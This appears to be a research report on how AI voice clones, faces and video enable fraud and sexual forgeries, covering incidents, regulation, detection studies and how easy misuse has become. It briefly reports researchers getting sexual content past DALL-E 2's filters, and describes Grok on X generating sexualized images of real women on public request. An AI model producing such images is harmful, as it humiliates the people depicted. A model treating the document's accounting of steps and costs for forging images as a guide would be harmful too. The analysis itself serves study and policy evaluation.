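In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked for an urgent payment to a Hungarian supplier, and the executive sent €220,000, then about $243,000. The Wall Street Journal reported the fraud that August, citing the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which believed the caller had used AI to copy the boss's voice, including his slight German accent. Nobody has published a recording or identified the software, so the caller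 could have been a skilled human mimic.

In 2019, American legislators worried mainly about political deepfakes. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) describes laws they passed before such fakes could become a problem in that election. Texas and California restricted deceptive election media, and a defence act required a report on foreign uses of deepfakes and set up a prize for detecting them. Some policy attention therefore came before any wave of misuse, which counts against the claim that concern begins only after a threshold is crossed. But the interest did not last, and no state passed another such election law until September 2022.

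Cheap instant voice cloning reached the public in January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its service. That March, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned about scammers who clone a relative's voice and stage an emergency. Arshad (2026) notes in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* that Fortune has also reported on such scams since 2023.

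On 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) reports that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the call and that Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, received $150 for making the audio. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, which offered instant voice cloning for as little as $5 a month.

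The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, responded on 8 February by ruling that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Automated calls that use one therefore generally need the recipient's consent. The FCC could move this fast partly because the law already existed and because the agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had to pay $1 million.

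New Hampshire charged Kramer with about two dozen crimes, including voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. An analyst who measured policy attention by convictions would therefore have missed the most famous voice clone of the period. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* likewise found no apparent prosecutions under the new state laws in the most recent elections.

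In early February 2024, between the call and the ruling, Hong Kong police disclosed a much larger fraud. A finance worker had paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like his chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad writes that the worker had suspected phishing until he saw familiar faces on the call. In May the press identified the worker's employer as the British engineering firm Arup.

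Scammers have since used cloning for both larger thefts and more ordinary scams. Cole (2026) reports in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that in February 2026 scammers cloned the managing partner of a law firm and a private bank transferred $108 million. That October, a resident of Osceola County, Florida, received a voicemail in the local sheriff's cloned voice. Huffman (2026) reports in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* that the FTC issued another alert in November 2026 about scammers who clone a loved one's voice.

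National figures for complaints involving AI begin only with 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million. AI-related payment fraud, which includes chatbot-written emails as well as cloned voices, cost businesses another $30 million, slightly more than Arup alone lost.

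No comparable total exists for 2026 yet. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, and Huffman was still using them on 1 December. In 2026 the FBI also updated a warning about fraudsters who pose as staff of its complaint centre and use AI-generated videos to deceive people who have already lost money to scams.

### Was the robocall the trigger?

The robocall can't have prompted the election-deepfake bills that came before it. Public Citizen's list includes at least nine that legislators introduced or enacted during 2023, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan passed laws that year. Wisconsin legislators introduced a bill that November, and its companion in the other chamber became law the following March. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit that law to the robocall.

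The national figures suggest the same thing. More than half of the 407 AI bills that BSA counted were introduced in January 2024, but many legislatures open their sessions that month, and the call came only in the last third of it. Sponsors must have drafted many of the bills before the call.

Two other incidents could also have triggered the jump in concern. Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online in the same month as the robocall, and the Arup fraud became public days later. Yearly or even monthly data can't separate the effects of three incidents this close together. The FCC ruling is easier to connect to the robocall, because it concerned the same technology and method of delivery. But the FCC's inquiry had begun two months before the call, so the call probably affected the timing of the ruling more than its content.

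Asking what would probably have happened without the incident is one way to avoid mistaking a trigger for a cause. Cheap voice cloning, official warnings, a federal inquiry and several state laws all existed before the robocall, and another convincing fake would almost certainly have appeared during the election year. Without the call, the ruling might have come some months later. If cheap cloning had not existed, Kramer would have needed a good impressionist, and the call would have had less signal value because it would have been a familiar kind of dirty trick.

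### Comparing 2019 with 2024

The energy-firm caller and Kramer both used a trusted person's voice to get people to do something they would not otherwise have done. One aimed at money and the other at votes, but both intended to deceive, so something else must explain the difference in response. There are several possibilities.

The price of voice cloning is consistent with the claim that access matters. By 2024 anyone with $5 could clone a voice, so the robocall was a sign that many more such calls were possible. But nobody knows what the 2019 caller paid or whether he wrote the software himself.

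Voice clones may also have become more realistic. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners took an ElevenLabs clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. There is no such result for the 2019 voice, but it fooled a man who knew the speaker.

The effects of the election and the victim's fame are harder to separate, because the robocall involved both. The Arup fraud involved neither an election nor a celebrity, and newspapers around the world still covered it. But Arup lost about a hundred times as much as the energy firm, so the size of the loss could explain the coverage.

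India provides a partial test of whether fame and an election are enough to produce a binding rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes fake videos of two film actors endorsing a party during the 2024 campaign, along with synthetic audio of at least two serving politicians. The official response that year was advisory and had no statutory force, so those two factors are evidently not enough.

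The cases also differ in ways that have little to do with AI. Thousands of voters received the robocall, and broadcasters could play a recording of it, whereas one executive heard the 2019 caller. A regulator had a law it could apply to the robocall, but no single agency had an obvious duty to respond to a private fraud across several European countries.

Two cases can't show which difference triggered the jump in concern. Even four yes-or-no differences (a cheap tool, a more realistic voice, an election, a famous victim) make 16 possible combinations, and the 2019 and 2024 cases cover only two. The choice of cases is also biased, since the robocall was included because it became famous. A better study would collect every voice-clone incident reported since 2019, including the forgotten ones, record these features for each, and measure news coverage over the following 30 days. If price matters,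 similar incidents should get more coverage after January 2023 than before it, even without an election or a famous victim.

### When the label changes and the crime does not

Calls from a "grandchild" in trouble are much older than voice cloning. If police and victims start to call them AI scams, an analyst who counts uses of the new name will mistake an old crime for a new one. Cole's report shows how uncertain the label can be. In the same week as the Florida case, people in Georgia and Pennsylvania reported similar calls about missed jury duty or arrest warrants. Those reports did not mention AI, though they described callers who sometimes sounded like local officers. Whether a call is counted as an AI scam could therefore depend on what the victim suspected.

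Counts of laws have the same problem. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 174 state deepfake laws since 2019, 82 percent of them from 2024 and 2025. The report notes that Congress banned computer-generated child sexual abuse images in 1996, and that states have passed laws with similar language since the 1990s. The tracker includes such laws only if legislators introduced them in 2019 or later. That rule is reasonable for a tracker of deepfake laws, but it makes part of the category look newer than it is.

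The FBI's AI figure is the clearest example of a jump caused by a change in the reporting form. The bureau added the AI label in 2025, and its tables for victims aged 60 and over mark the 2023 and 2024 entries as not captured, which is different from zero. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) described the change correctly, but a chart that rises from zero in 2024 to 22,364 in 2025 would show a large increase that nobody measured. Government Technology reports that police in North Texas were already warning about callers who mimicked relatives before the FBI tracked AI.

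The label also covers any complaint that refers to AI, so the count includes victims who wrongly blame a clone and misses those who never suspect a real one. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI was involved. The share of scams linked to AI also seems to depend heavily on how they are counted. In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, 12 percent of reported scams in 2025 involved AI or a deepfake, compared with about 2 percent of complaints to the FBI.

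Analysts can partly correct for a new label by treating the years before it as missing data and applying the new definition to a random sample of old complaints to estimate what the count would have been. They can also follow an older, wider category whose definition has stayed the same. Complaints about romance and confidence fraud from people aged 60 and over, which include grandparent scams, rose from 6,740 in 2023 to 7,626 in 2024 and 10,188 in 2025. Voice cloning may have contributed to the faster growth in 2025, but most of these scams need no cloned voice. If AI-labelled complaints rise in 2026 while the wider category stays level, victims are probably relabelling an old crime. If both rise, and the sampled complaints describe more cloned voices, a real increase is the better explanation.

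## Testing whether people can tell a fake from the real thing

To find out whether concern jumped after fakes crossed a realism threshold, an analyst has to date both events. Researchers usually look for a crossing by giving people a mix of real and fake recordings or pictures and counting how often they judge correctly. The score depends on the quality of the fakes, but also on what the researchers ask, what they tell people beforehand and how they count the answers.

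### Choosing the task

In a *naturalness* test, listeners judge whether a voice is human or synthetic, and in an *identity* test, they judge whether two recordings come from the same person. A cloned voice can sound entirely human without sounding much like the person it copies, so it can pass the first test and fail the second. A fraudster posing as a bank clerk needs only a natural voice, but one posing as somebody's daughter has to sound like her too.

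Researchers can play listeners one clip at a time, or a real clip and a fake one as a pair. The paired test is easier, since the listener only has to pick the more artificial of the two. The single-clip test is closer to a phone call, where the person who answers hears one voice and can compare it only with a memory.

Even when people judge clips one at a time, the other clips in the test affect their answers. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played the same 40 human recordings to two groups of 50 listeners. The group that heard them mixed with generic AI voices labelled 81 percent of the human recordings as human, while the group that heard them mixed with voice clones labelled only 62 percent as human, perhaps because the clones were good enough to make listeners doubt themselves.

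Listeners who know that some voices are fake will listen for flaws. Barrington and colleagues told the people in their naturalness test that some voices were fake and played them two examples of each kind, but told those in their identity test nothing about AI. Hearing examples may not help much. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in English and Mandarin in which hearing fakes beforehand improved detection only slightly.

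Sound quality also matters. Barrington and colleagues used clean audio files, but an ordinary phone line cuts off the higher frequencies and a bad connection removes more of the sound, so listeners may not hear some of the faults in a call.

Knowing the speaker probably helps people detect a fake voice. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reviews research showing that people match voices they know more accurately than strangers' voices. Tests that use strangers' voices may therefore underestimate how well a mother would detect a copy of her son's voice.

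### Sensitivity and bias

The share of correct answers depends both on how well people can perceive a difference and on how readily they call something fake. A listener who calls every clip fake will label all the fakes correctly, even if they cannot hear any difference. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures the two separately.

Suppose every clip leaves an impression of artificiality, and these impressions form one bell curve for real clips and another for fakes. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Let *H* be the share of fakes that people call fake, and *F* the share of real clips that they wrongly call fake. Then

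d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. If people call real and fake clips fake equally often, d′ is 0.

*Response bias* is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. It is zero for a listener who favours neither answer, positive for one who favours "real" and negative for one who favours "fake".

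A suspicious listener might call 84 percent of fakes and 50 percent of real clips fake, while a trusting one calls 50 percent of fakes and 16 percent of real clips fake. Both have a d′ of 1, meaning they are equally good at telling fakes from real clips, and both are right about 67 percent of the time if half the clips are fake. A newspaper that printed only the share of fakes detected, 84 percent against 50, would make the suspicious listener look far more perceptive.

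### Why "no better than chance" is not enough

Finding no statistically significant difference between a score and chance doesn't show that people can't tell fake from real, though researchers often conclude that it does. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if d′ were exactly zero, and a small or noisy study may not produce a surprising result even when people can hear a difference.

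Lavan and colleagues ran their test of clones twice in October 2024. In the first experiment, the average d′ was 0.10, which was not significantly above zero (p = 0.100), and they concluded that listeners had "no sensitivity" to the difference. Six days later, they played the same clones, together with the generic AI voices, to another 50 listeners. The average d′ was 0.13, which was significantly above zero (p = 0.018). The averages are almost the same, but a reader who looked only at significance would think the experiments disagreed.

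An *equivalence test* presumes that there is a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. Researchers choose a margin in advance, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, then check whether their data rule out anything larger. They usually calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for d′ and see whether all of it lies within the margin.

Suppose the margin is 0.3, at which an unbiased listener would judge 56 percent of single clips correctly. The averages and standard deviations that Lavan and colleagues report give intervals of about 0.00 to 0.20 for one experiment and 0.04 to 0.22 for the other. Both intervals are below 0.3, so both experiments pass. Both would fail with a margin of 0.1, at which the listener would be right 52 percent of the time. Researchers therefore have to fix the margin before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose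 one that gives the answer they want.

These intervals allow for differences among listeners but not among voices, and each of the 40 speakers contributed only one sentence. The clones also had some advantages. Lavan and colleagues made each one from about four minutes of speech and regenerated clips with obvious faults. They also removed breaths and background noise from both the real and fake recordings, and those sounds may help people recognize a real person.

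### Voice clones

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service and recruited 604 listeners online. In the identity test, 304 of them heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. They took the clone for the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. The median listener answered "same" for 83 percent of pairs of a clone and its original, 100 percent of pairs of real recordings of one person, and 11 percent of pairs of different people with similar voices. Because listeners could usually tell similar voices apart, their "same" answers are evidence that the clones were convincing, though less so than real recordings.

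The other 300 listeners took the naturalness test, in which half the clips were clones. They correctly classified 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the real voices, so they called 32.6 percent of the real voices fake. This gives

d′ ≈ *z*(0.608) − *z*(0.326) ≈ 0.274 + 0.451 ≈ 0.73

The sensitivity estimate is approximate because it comes from group averages. It is low but clearly above zero. An unbiased listener with this sensitivity would judge about 64 percent of single clips correctly, and would be correct about 70 percent of the time when choosing between a real clip and a fake one.

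The clips lasted five seconds on average, and people did better with longer ones and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57 percent for scripted clips and 77 percent for unscripted ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. Barrington and colleagues suggest that people who suspect a caller should ask open-ended questions to keep the conversation going.

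Three earlier studies put people's accuracy at telling fakes from the real thing at 70, 73 and 80 percent. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 37.5 percent, which it describes as below chance. Its 22 American participants listened to the openings of 16 simulated scam calls, half with AI voices and half with people reading the same scripts.

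That description is misleading, because participants could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who gave that answer for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would score 37.5 percent on average. The researchers also found a d′ of about zero, so these listeners could hear no useful difference between the AI and human voices, but there is no sign that they did worse than guessing. The test used only two AI voices and two human speakers. The AI voices were generic and did not imitate anyone, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can detect cloned voices.

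These studies differ too much to be read as a trend, even though their scores fall over time from 80 percent to under 40. The earlier ones used less advanced tools and short clips, and one of them had only one English speaker and one Chinese speaker. Bhatti and colleagues allowed a third answer and wrote hesitations such as "um" into their scripts, which listeners often took as a sign of a human speaker.

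*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews studies of how well people detect fake speech. Many report accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, but one reports 16 percent for recordings that mixed real and fake speech. People do better in their native language, and training can help. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same test with similar listeners each time a new generation of tools came out.

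Newer tools don't always produce more alarming scores. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 public figures, using clones from Cartesia Sonic 3, a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent in the older study.

Most of the gap between 59 and 80 percent seems to come from differences in the recordings, not from clones becoming worse. Tang and Groh's listeners recognized two real recordings of one person as the same only 69 percent of the time when the recordings came from different occasions, compared with 91 percent for two parts of one recording. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded all their clips through the same web application, probably in one sitting, which would make real pairs easy to match. A clone passed about 86 percent as often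 as a real recording in Tang and Groh's test and 83 percent as often in Barrington and colleagues' older study, based on its medians, though this comparison is rough.

### Has voice cloning crossed an "indistinguishable threshold"?

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who studies deepfakes, wrote in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (December 2025) that voice cloning had crossed what he would call the "indistinguishable threshold". He added that a few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing clone, but he cited no listening test. His evidence about voices was that some major retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day. This shows that criminals use the technology, but not that listeners can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

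Lavan and colleagues' experiments support him. More than a year before he wrote, their clones were nearly indistinguishable from real voices in short, clean sentences, though they needed minutes of source audio rather than seconds. The d′ of 0.73 from Barrington and colleagues is evidence against his view, but their clones also date from 2024 or earlier, so the result can't refute a statement about the end of 2025.

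In a more recent test by Tang and Groh, listeners still accepted clones less often than real recordings. But the researchers asked about the speaker's identity, and a clone that doesn't quite sound like its original may still sound human.

Research from Lyu's group also suggests that no single threshold fits all voices. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 67 Mandarin speakers compared cloned voices with the originals. In their ratings, clones of standard speakers resembled the originals more closely than clones of heavily accented speakers did. Ratings also differed among the three cloning tools, and ElevenLabs generally received the lowest.

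Lyu claimed that synthetic media are realistic enough to fool non-experts in many everyday situations, particularly low-resolution video calls and social media. For voices, the evidence supports this when the clip is short and the listener doesn't know the speaker well. If he also meant that nobody can tell any clone from its original, the data contradict him. Voice cloning can therefore have crossed the realism threshold for a brief voicemail but not for a long conversation between old friends.

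### Faces and other still images

AI-generated faces seemed to reach this point earlier. Before diffusion models, developers generated faces with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and another tries to detect them. Barrington and colleagues cite two studies in which people did no better than chance at telling such faces from real ones. Nightingale and Farid found in 2022 that people even rated the generated faces more trustworthy than real ones, according to *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026). Other researchers found that some AI faces, especially white ones, pass as human more often than photographs of real people do, an effect they call *hyperrealism*.

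However, a GAN face usually did not show a particular person. It could serve as the photo on a fake profile, but it was little use to someone who wanted a sexual image of a classmate. That misuse therefore did not become possible when generated faces in general crossed the realism threshold.

Recent tests have produced differing results. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* begins with an experiment on faces made with ChatGPT. People correctly identified 62 percent of the real photographs but only 20 percent of the synthetic ones, for an overall accuracy of 41 percent. This gives a d′ of *z*(0.20) − *z*(0.38) ≈ −0.54. A negative d′, unlike a d′ of zero, means that people perceived a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They judged the synthetic images real more often than they did the photographs, so the two were, strictly speaking,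 distinguishable.

In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, published within months of that study, Kim and Kim (2026) also used ChatGPT, along with Google's Imagen 3, and found almost the opposite. Their 1,664 participants correctly told real faces from fake ones 85.2 percent of the time. The participants had four practice trials with feedback, and the researchers made the fakes by asking the models to recreate real photographs. Many participants said they relied on texture or a painting-like appearance, so the style of these images may have given the fakes away.

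Results also depend on who is judging. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiment and found that accuracy fell from about 88 percent among people in their twenties to 66 percent among those in their sixties. Barrington and colleagues found no such age effect for voices. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that people with exceptional face-recognition skills spotted GAN faces better than others did, so a fake that fools the average person may not fool them.

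Even if people can no longer detect a fake, a phone company or social media platform might still be able to using AI. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to 19 AI models. The best models from June 2026 only matched young adults, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released about four weeks later, scored 92.8 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for people in their twenties.

There is less research on other still images. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of landscapes, buildings and interiors in which people did moderately well overall but much worse with images from more advanced models. Because the study tested different generators, it is better evidence than any comparison of scores from separate studies that detection gets harder as the technology improves.

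### Video

Viewers in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) had some ability to tell fakes from real clips, although the paper is subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips of people speaking. They correctly identified 52.6 percent of the fakes, which the researchers call near chance, but called only 24 percent of the real clips fake. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called about the same share of the fakes fake, so chance here was about 24 percent, not 50. Their d′ was about 0.77, slightly higher than for the voices in Barrington and colleagues' study.

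The subtitle does fit one of the generators, LTX 2.3, an open-weight model that can animate the first frame of a real video. Viewers identified only 25.2 percent of the fakes it made this way. If every answer is treated as independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for d′ runs from about −0.2 to 0.3, so these clips just pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3. At the other extreme, viewers caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

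Popularity was a poor predictor of how often viewers caught a model's fakes, so finding out whether a model can deceive people requires testing it with human viewers. Of the seven models that Shykula and colleagues tested, Grok Imagine had the highest rating on a leaderboard for video generators and HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest. Yet when both worked from a written description, viewers caught only 42.7 percent of HunyuanVideo's clips.

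Other video studies found moderate accuracy. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 clips, half of them real, and found an average accuracy of 60 percent. Viewers often mistook nature scenes for AI-generated video. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), reviewers correctly labelled 60.3 percent of generated videos and 71.9 percent of real ones, and results differed greatly among generators.

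The table lists the studies that report separate scores for real and fake material. The d′ values come from group averages, except those from Lavan and colleagues, who calculated one for each listener.

| Study | Material | Fakes identified | Real items identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | Cleaned voice clones | 42% | 62% | 0.10 |
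| *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, first experiment | ChatGPT faces | 20% | 62% | −0.54 |
| Kim and colleagues, all ages | ChatGPT and Imagen 3 portraits | 84.7% | 85.7% | 2.1 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Muted videos of speakers | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.77 |
| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis videos | 60.3% | 71.9% | 0.8–1.0, depending on how "uncertain" counts |

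### From the laboratory to the phone call

A frightened parent on the phone is probably much easier to fool than a laboratory listener. The listener sits in a quiet room with nothing at stake and attends only to the voice, while the parent hears someone crying and has to decide quickly whether to send money. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay less attention to a voice in real life and so be easier to deceive. Researchers can't easily measure this effect, because doing so would mean frightening volunteers. A parent knows their child's voice better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, but grandparent scams fooled relatives even without voice cloning.

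People also have less reason to suspect a fake in daily life than in a test. Half the clips in a typical test are fake, whereas nearly every call from a relative is genuine. Someone as suspicious as Barrington and colleagues' listeners would doubt a third of all genuine calls, which nobody could keep up for long. With a d′ of 0.73, a parent willing to doubt only one genuine call in 100 would have a *z*(*H*) of 0.73 − 2.33 = −1.60 and catch only about 5 percent of clones. Even with a d′ of 2.4, the level young adults reached with portraits, someone this trusting would miss nearly half the fakes. People can therefore achieve respectable accuracy in a test on a fake that would almost always fool them in daily life.

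An average score also obscures how convincing the best fakes are, because it combines results from good and bad clips. A fraudster can generate ten versions of a message and send only the most convincing one. In Lavan and colleagues' experiments, some voice clones sounded more real to listeners than recordings of the people they copied.

Tests may overstate the danger of fakes that circulate in public. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* points out that most tests have people judge a fixed set of clips alone. Thousands of people may examine a fake news photograph, and one of them may recognize the building or find the original picture. A parent who receives a fake phone call has to judge it without that help.

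Some misuse doesn't depend on deception. If a pupil makes a nude image of a classmate and everyone who sees it knows it is fake, the image would fail a realism test, but the classmate would still be humiliated.

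## Measuring the skill, money and time a misuse takes

Measuring how hard forged nudes are to make and circulate is more useful than testing how realistic they look. A forged nude can do harm without fooling anyone, so realism can't explain when such images became a public problem. To measure the difficulty, an evaluator can list every step from wanting the image to publishing it and record the skill, money, time and equipment each step takes.

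### Counting the steps

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps a perpetrator used to have to take: get a capable tool, find and upload photographs of the target, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere else. Different people get stuck at different steps. A pupil may have dozens of photographs of a classmate but no computer that can run an image model, while a programmer with such a computer may not dare to post the result.

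The definition of the accessibility threshold is too vague to test. An evaluator has to choose a reference user, for example a 15-year-old with a phone and no programming experience, and set limits, such as an hour's work and $5. A misuse might then count as accessible once half of these users could complete every step within those limits.

Advertised prices understate the cost of a usable image, because some attempts fail. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a usable image costs *c*/*p* on average. If an attempt costs six cents and one in five succeeds, the average is 30 cents. The same formula gives the average time when *c* is the time each attempt takes.

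Making the hardest step easier increases misuse the most. Suppose, using invented figures, that of the people who want such an image, 10 percent can get a working tool, 80 percent have suitable photographs, 50 percent can operate the tool and 50 percent would post the result. If these factors are independent, 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2 percent, will publish an image. Giving everyone suitable photographs raises the share only to 2.5 percent, but giving everyone a working tool raises it to 20 percent. In reality the factors overlap, since someone who can find a tool can often operate it too. Multiplying separate estimates therefore tends to make a misuse look harder than it is, so it is better to watch the same people attempt the whole sequence.

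Evaluators can't ask volunteers to forge sexual images of real people, but they can time volunteers on a harmless edit that takes the same steps, such as putting a consenting adult in a different coat. This measures the effort but doesn't show whether a service would refuse the real request. Regulators can examine a live service more directly. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the British communications regulator Ofcom announced in February 2026 an audit of the social network X and its built-in chatbot, Grok. Ofcom's researchers were to use accounts and devices that the regulator managed.

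### From Photoshop to a one-line request

| Method | Skill | Money and equipment | Time | Photographs of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoshop | Practised photo editor | Computer and editing software | Hours for a convincing result | One that matches the body |
| Face-swapping software, from 2017 | Substantial technical expertise | Powerful computer | Hours to days | Many |
| Personalized open-weight models, from 2022 | Ability to follow a guide | Computer with a good graphics card | Setup, then minutes per image | About 3 to 20 |
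| One-click services | None | Phone; as little as $0.06 per image | Minutes | One |
| Grok on X, from 29 December 2025 until the January restrictions | None | Phone and an X account | Seconds to write the request | One, often already on X |

Face-swapping software replaces the face in an existing picture or video with someone else's. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), it was so demanding that only a few skilled people could use it to make sexual forgeries. These people mostly chose female celebrities, whose photographs were easy to collect. Early undressing websites required much less skill, but Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools available before 2022 as some mix of difficult to use, inflexible, inefficient and unevenly realistic.

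Comparing two image models from 2022, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, helps to separate the effect of access from that of realism. Both could turn a typed description into a roughly photorealistic picture, but only Stable Diffusion is known to have become an effective tool for sexual forgeries. OpenAI protected DALL-E 2 with content filters, required users to register with a verified email address and state their intentions, and suspended suspicious accounts, though researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards. Anyone who downloaded Stable Diffusion faced none of these checks, and Stability AI had no practical way to enforce its terms of use.

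That person still needed a suitable computer, the patience to install the software, and some skill, but the open release meant they no longer needed anyone's permission. Volunteers soon reduced the skill required by building simple interfaces and sharing ready-made settings.

The comparison can't show how much of the later misuse was due to open weights alone. The training data also differed, and Stable Diffusion was at first poor at making fake images of a particular private person. DreamBooth, which solved that problem, came out a month later. An evaluator who tested only what Stability AI released in August would have underestimated how accessible the misuse was about to become. A useful test of an open-weight model therefore has to account for what other people are likely to build on it.

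The number of photographs a tool needs determines who can become a target. DreamBooth needed three to five. Cui and colleagues cite research on a later method that needed about 20 clear photographs. In that method, users train and share small add-on files for an image model. Current tools can work from one photograph. Almost everyone has at least one online, so people without the thousands that a celebrity has can also become targets.

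One-click services then removed the remaining technical work. The research firm Graphika, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images received more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Another company, ActiveFence, estimated that online threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023. Both figures suggest that ordinary users had found the tools, though neither measures the number of victims. Nudification had probably crossed the accessibility threshold for the 15-year-old with a phone by the end of 2023, and crude undressing had perhaps crossed it by 2021.

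### Have the targets changed?

If access matters, cheaper and simpler tools should make more private individuals targets of synthetic sexual images. Cui and colleagues looked for such a shift on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images. Over 41 days from 27 January 2026, they collected 80,366 posts and identified 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos of real people. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8 percent of these, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research.

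Much of this difference may come from the choice of site. The earlier figure comes from MrDeepFakes, a marketplace that allowed only celebrity targets, so it would have contained few private individuals however many people wanted deepfakes of them. The 4chan board had no such rule, and some of its most active producers refused requests for celebrities, which raised the share of private individuals there.

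Misclassification is a smaller problem. Cui and colleagues used an AI model to decide who was a celebrity, counting influencers with more than 10,000 followers as celebrities. The model was right for 88 of 100 images that they had labelled by hand. Even if every error was a failure to recognize a celebrity, non-celebrities would still make up about 44 percent.

The requests on the board are better evidence of what users wanted. Of 16,876 requests, 75 percent concerned non-celebrities. But people who want a forged image of a film star can often find one already made, while those who want one of a colleague have to make it or ask for it. Requests will therefore overstate non-celebrities' share of overall demand.

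Figures from Grok vary just as widely. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found recognizable public figures in only 6 percent of 20,000 images, though that sample included harmless pictures. Fontana and colleagues classified 23 percent of the targets in confirmed sexual requests as private individuals, but their model assigned people to the right public role only 52 percent of the time, and they think the true share of private individuals is higher. Tools now clearly make private individuals easy to target, but nobody can yet say how far targeting has shifted toward them from public figures. A sound comparison would follow one site with unchanged rules for several years.

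### Grok as a natural experiment

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people. Instead of following Fontana and colleagues' four steps, anyone who saw a woman's photograph on X could publicly reply with a single request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread.

The Grok case is the nearest thing to a *natural experiment* on access, meaning an event outside researchers' control that changes one condition and leaves others mostly unchanged. Realism hardly changed, because nudification apps could already produce convincing images, including more explicit ones than Grok's typical bikini pictures. Price also changed little, since the cheapest apps charged a few cents. But users no longer had to look for a disreputable website, upload a photograph or find somewhere to post the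 result.

The public, Ofcom and X responded quickly. By 3 January many people were complaining, as Fatimah reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026). Ofcom (2026) says it contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two weeks after the feature appeared. On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying users, and on 14 January it added technical restrictions on undressing people. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the first restriction to 8 January.

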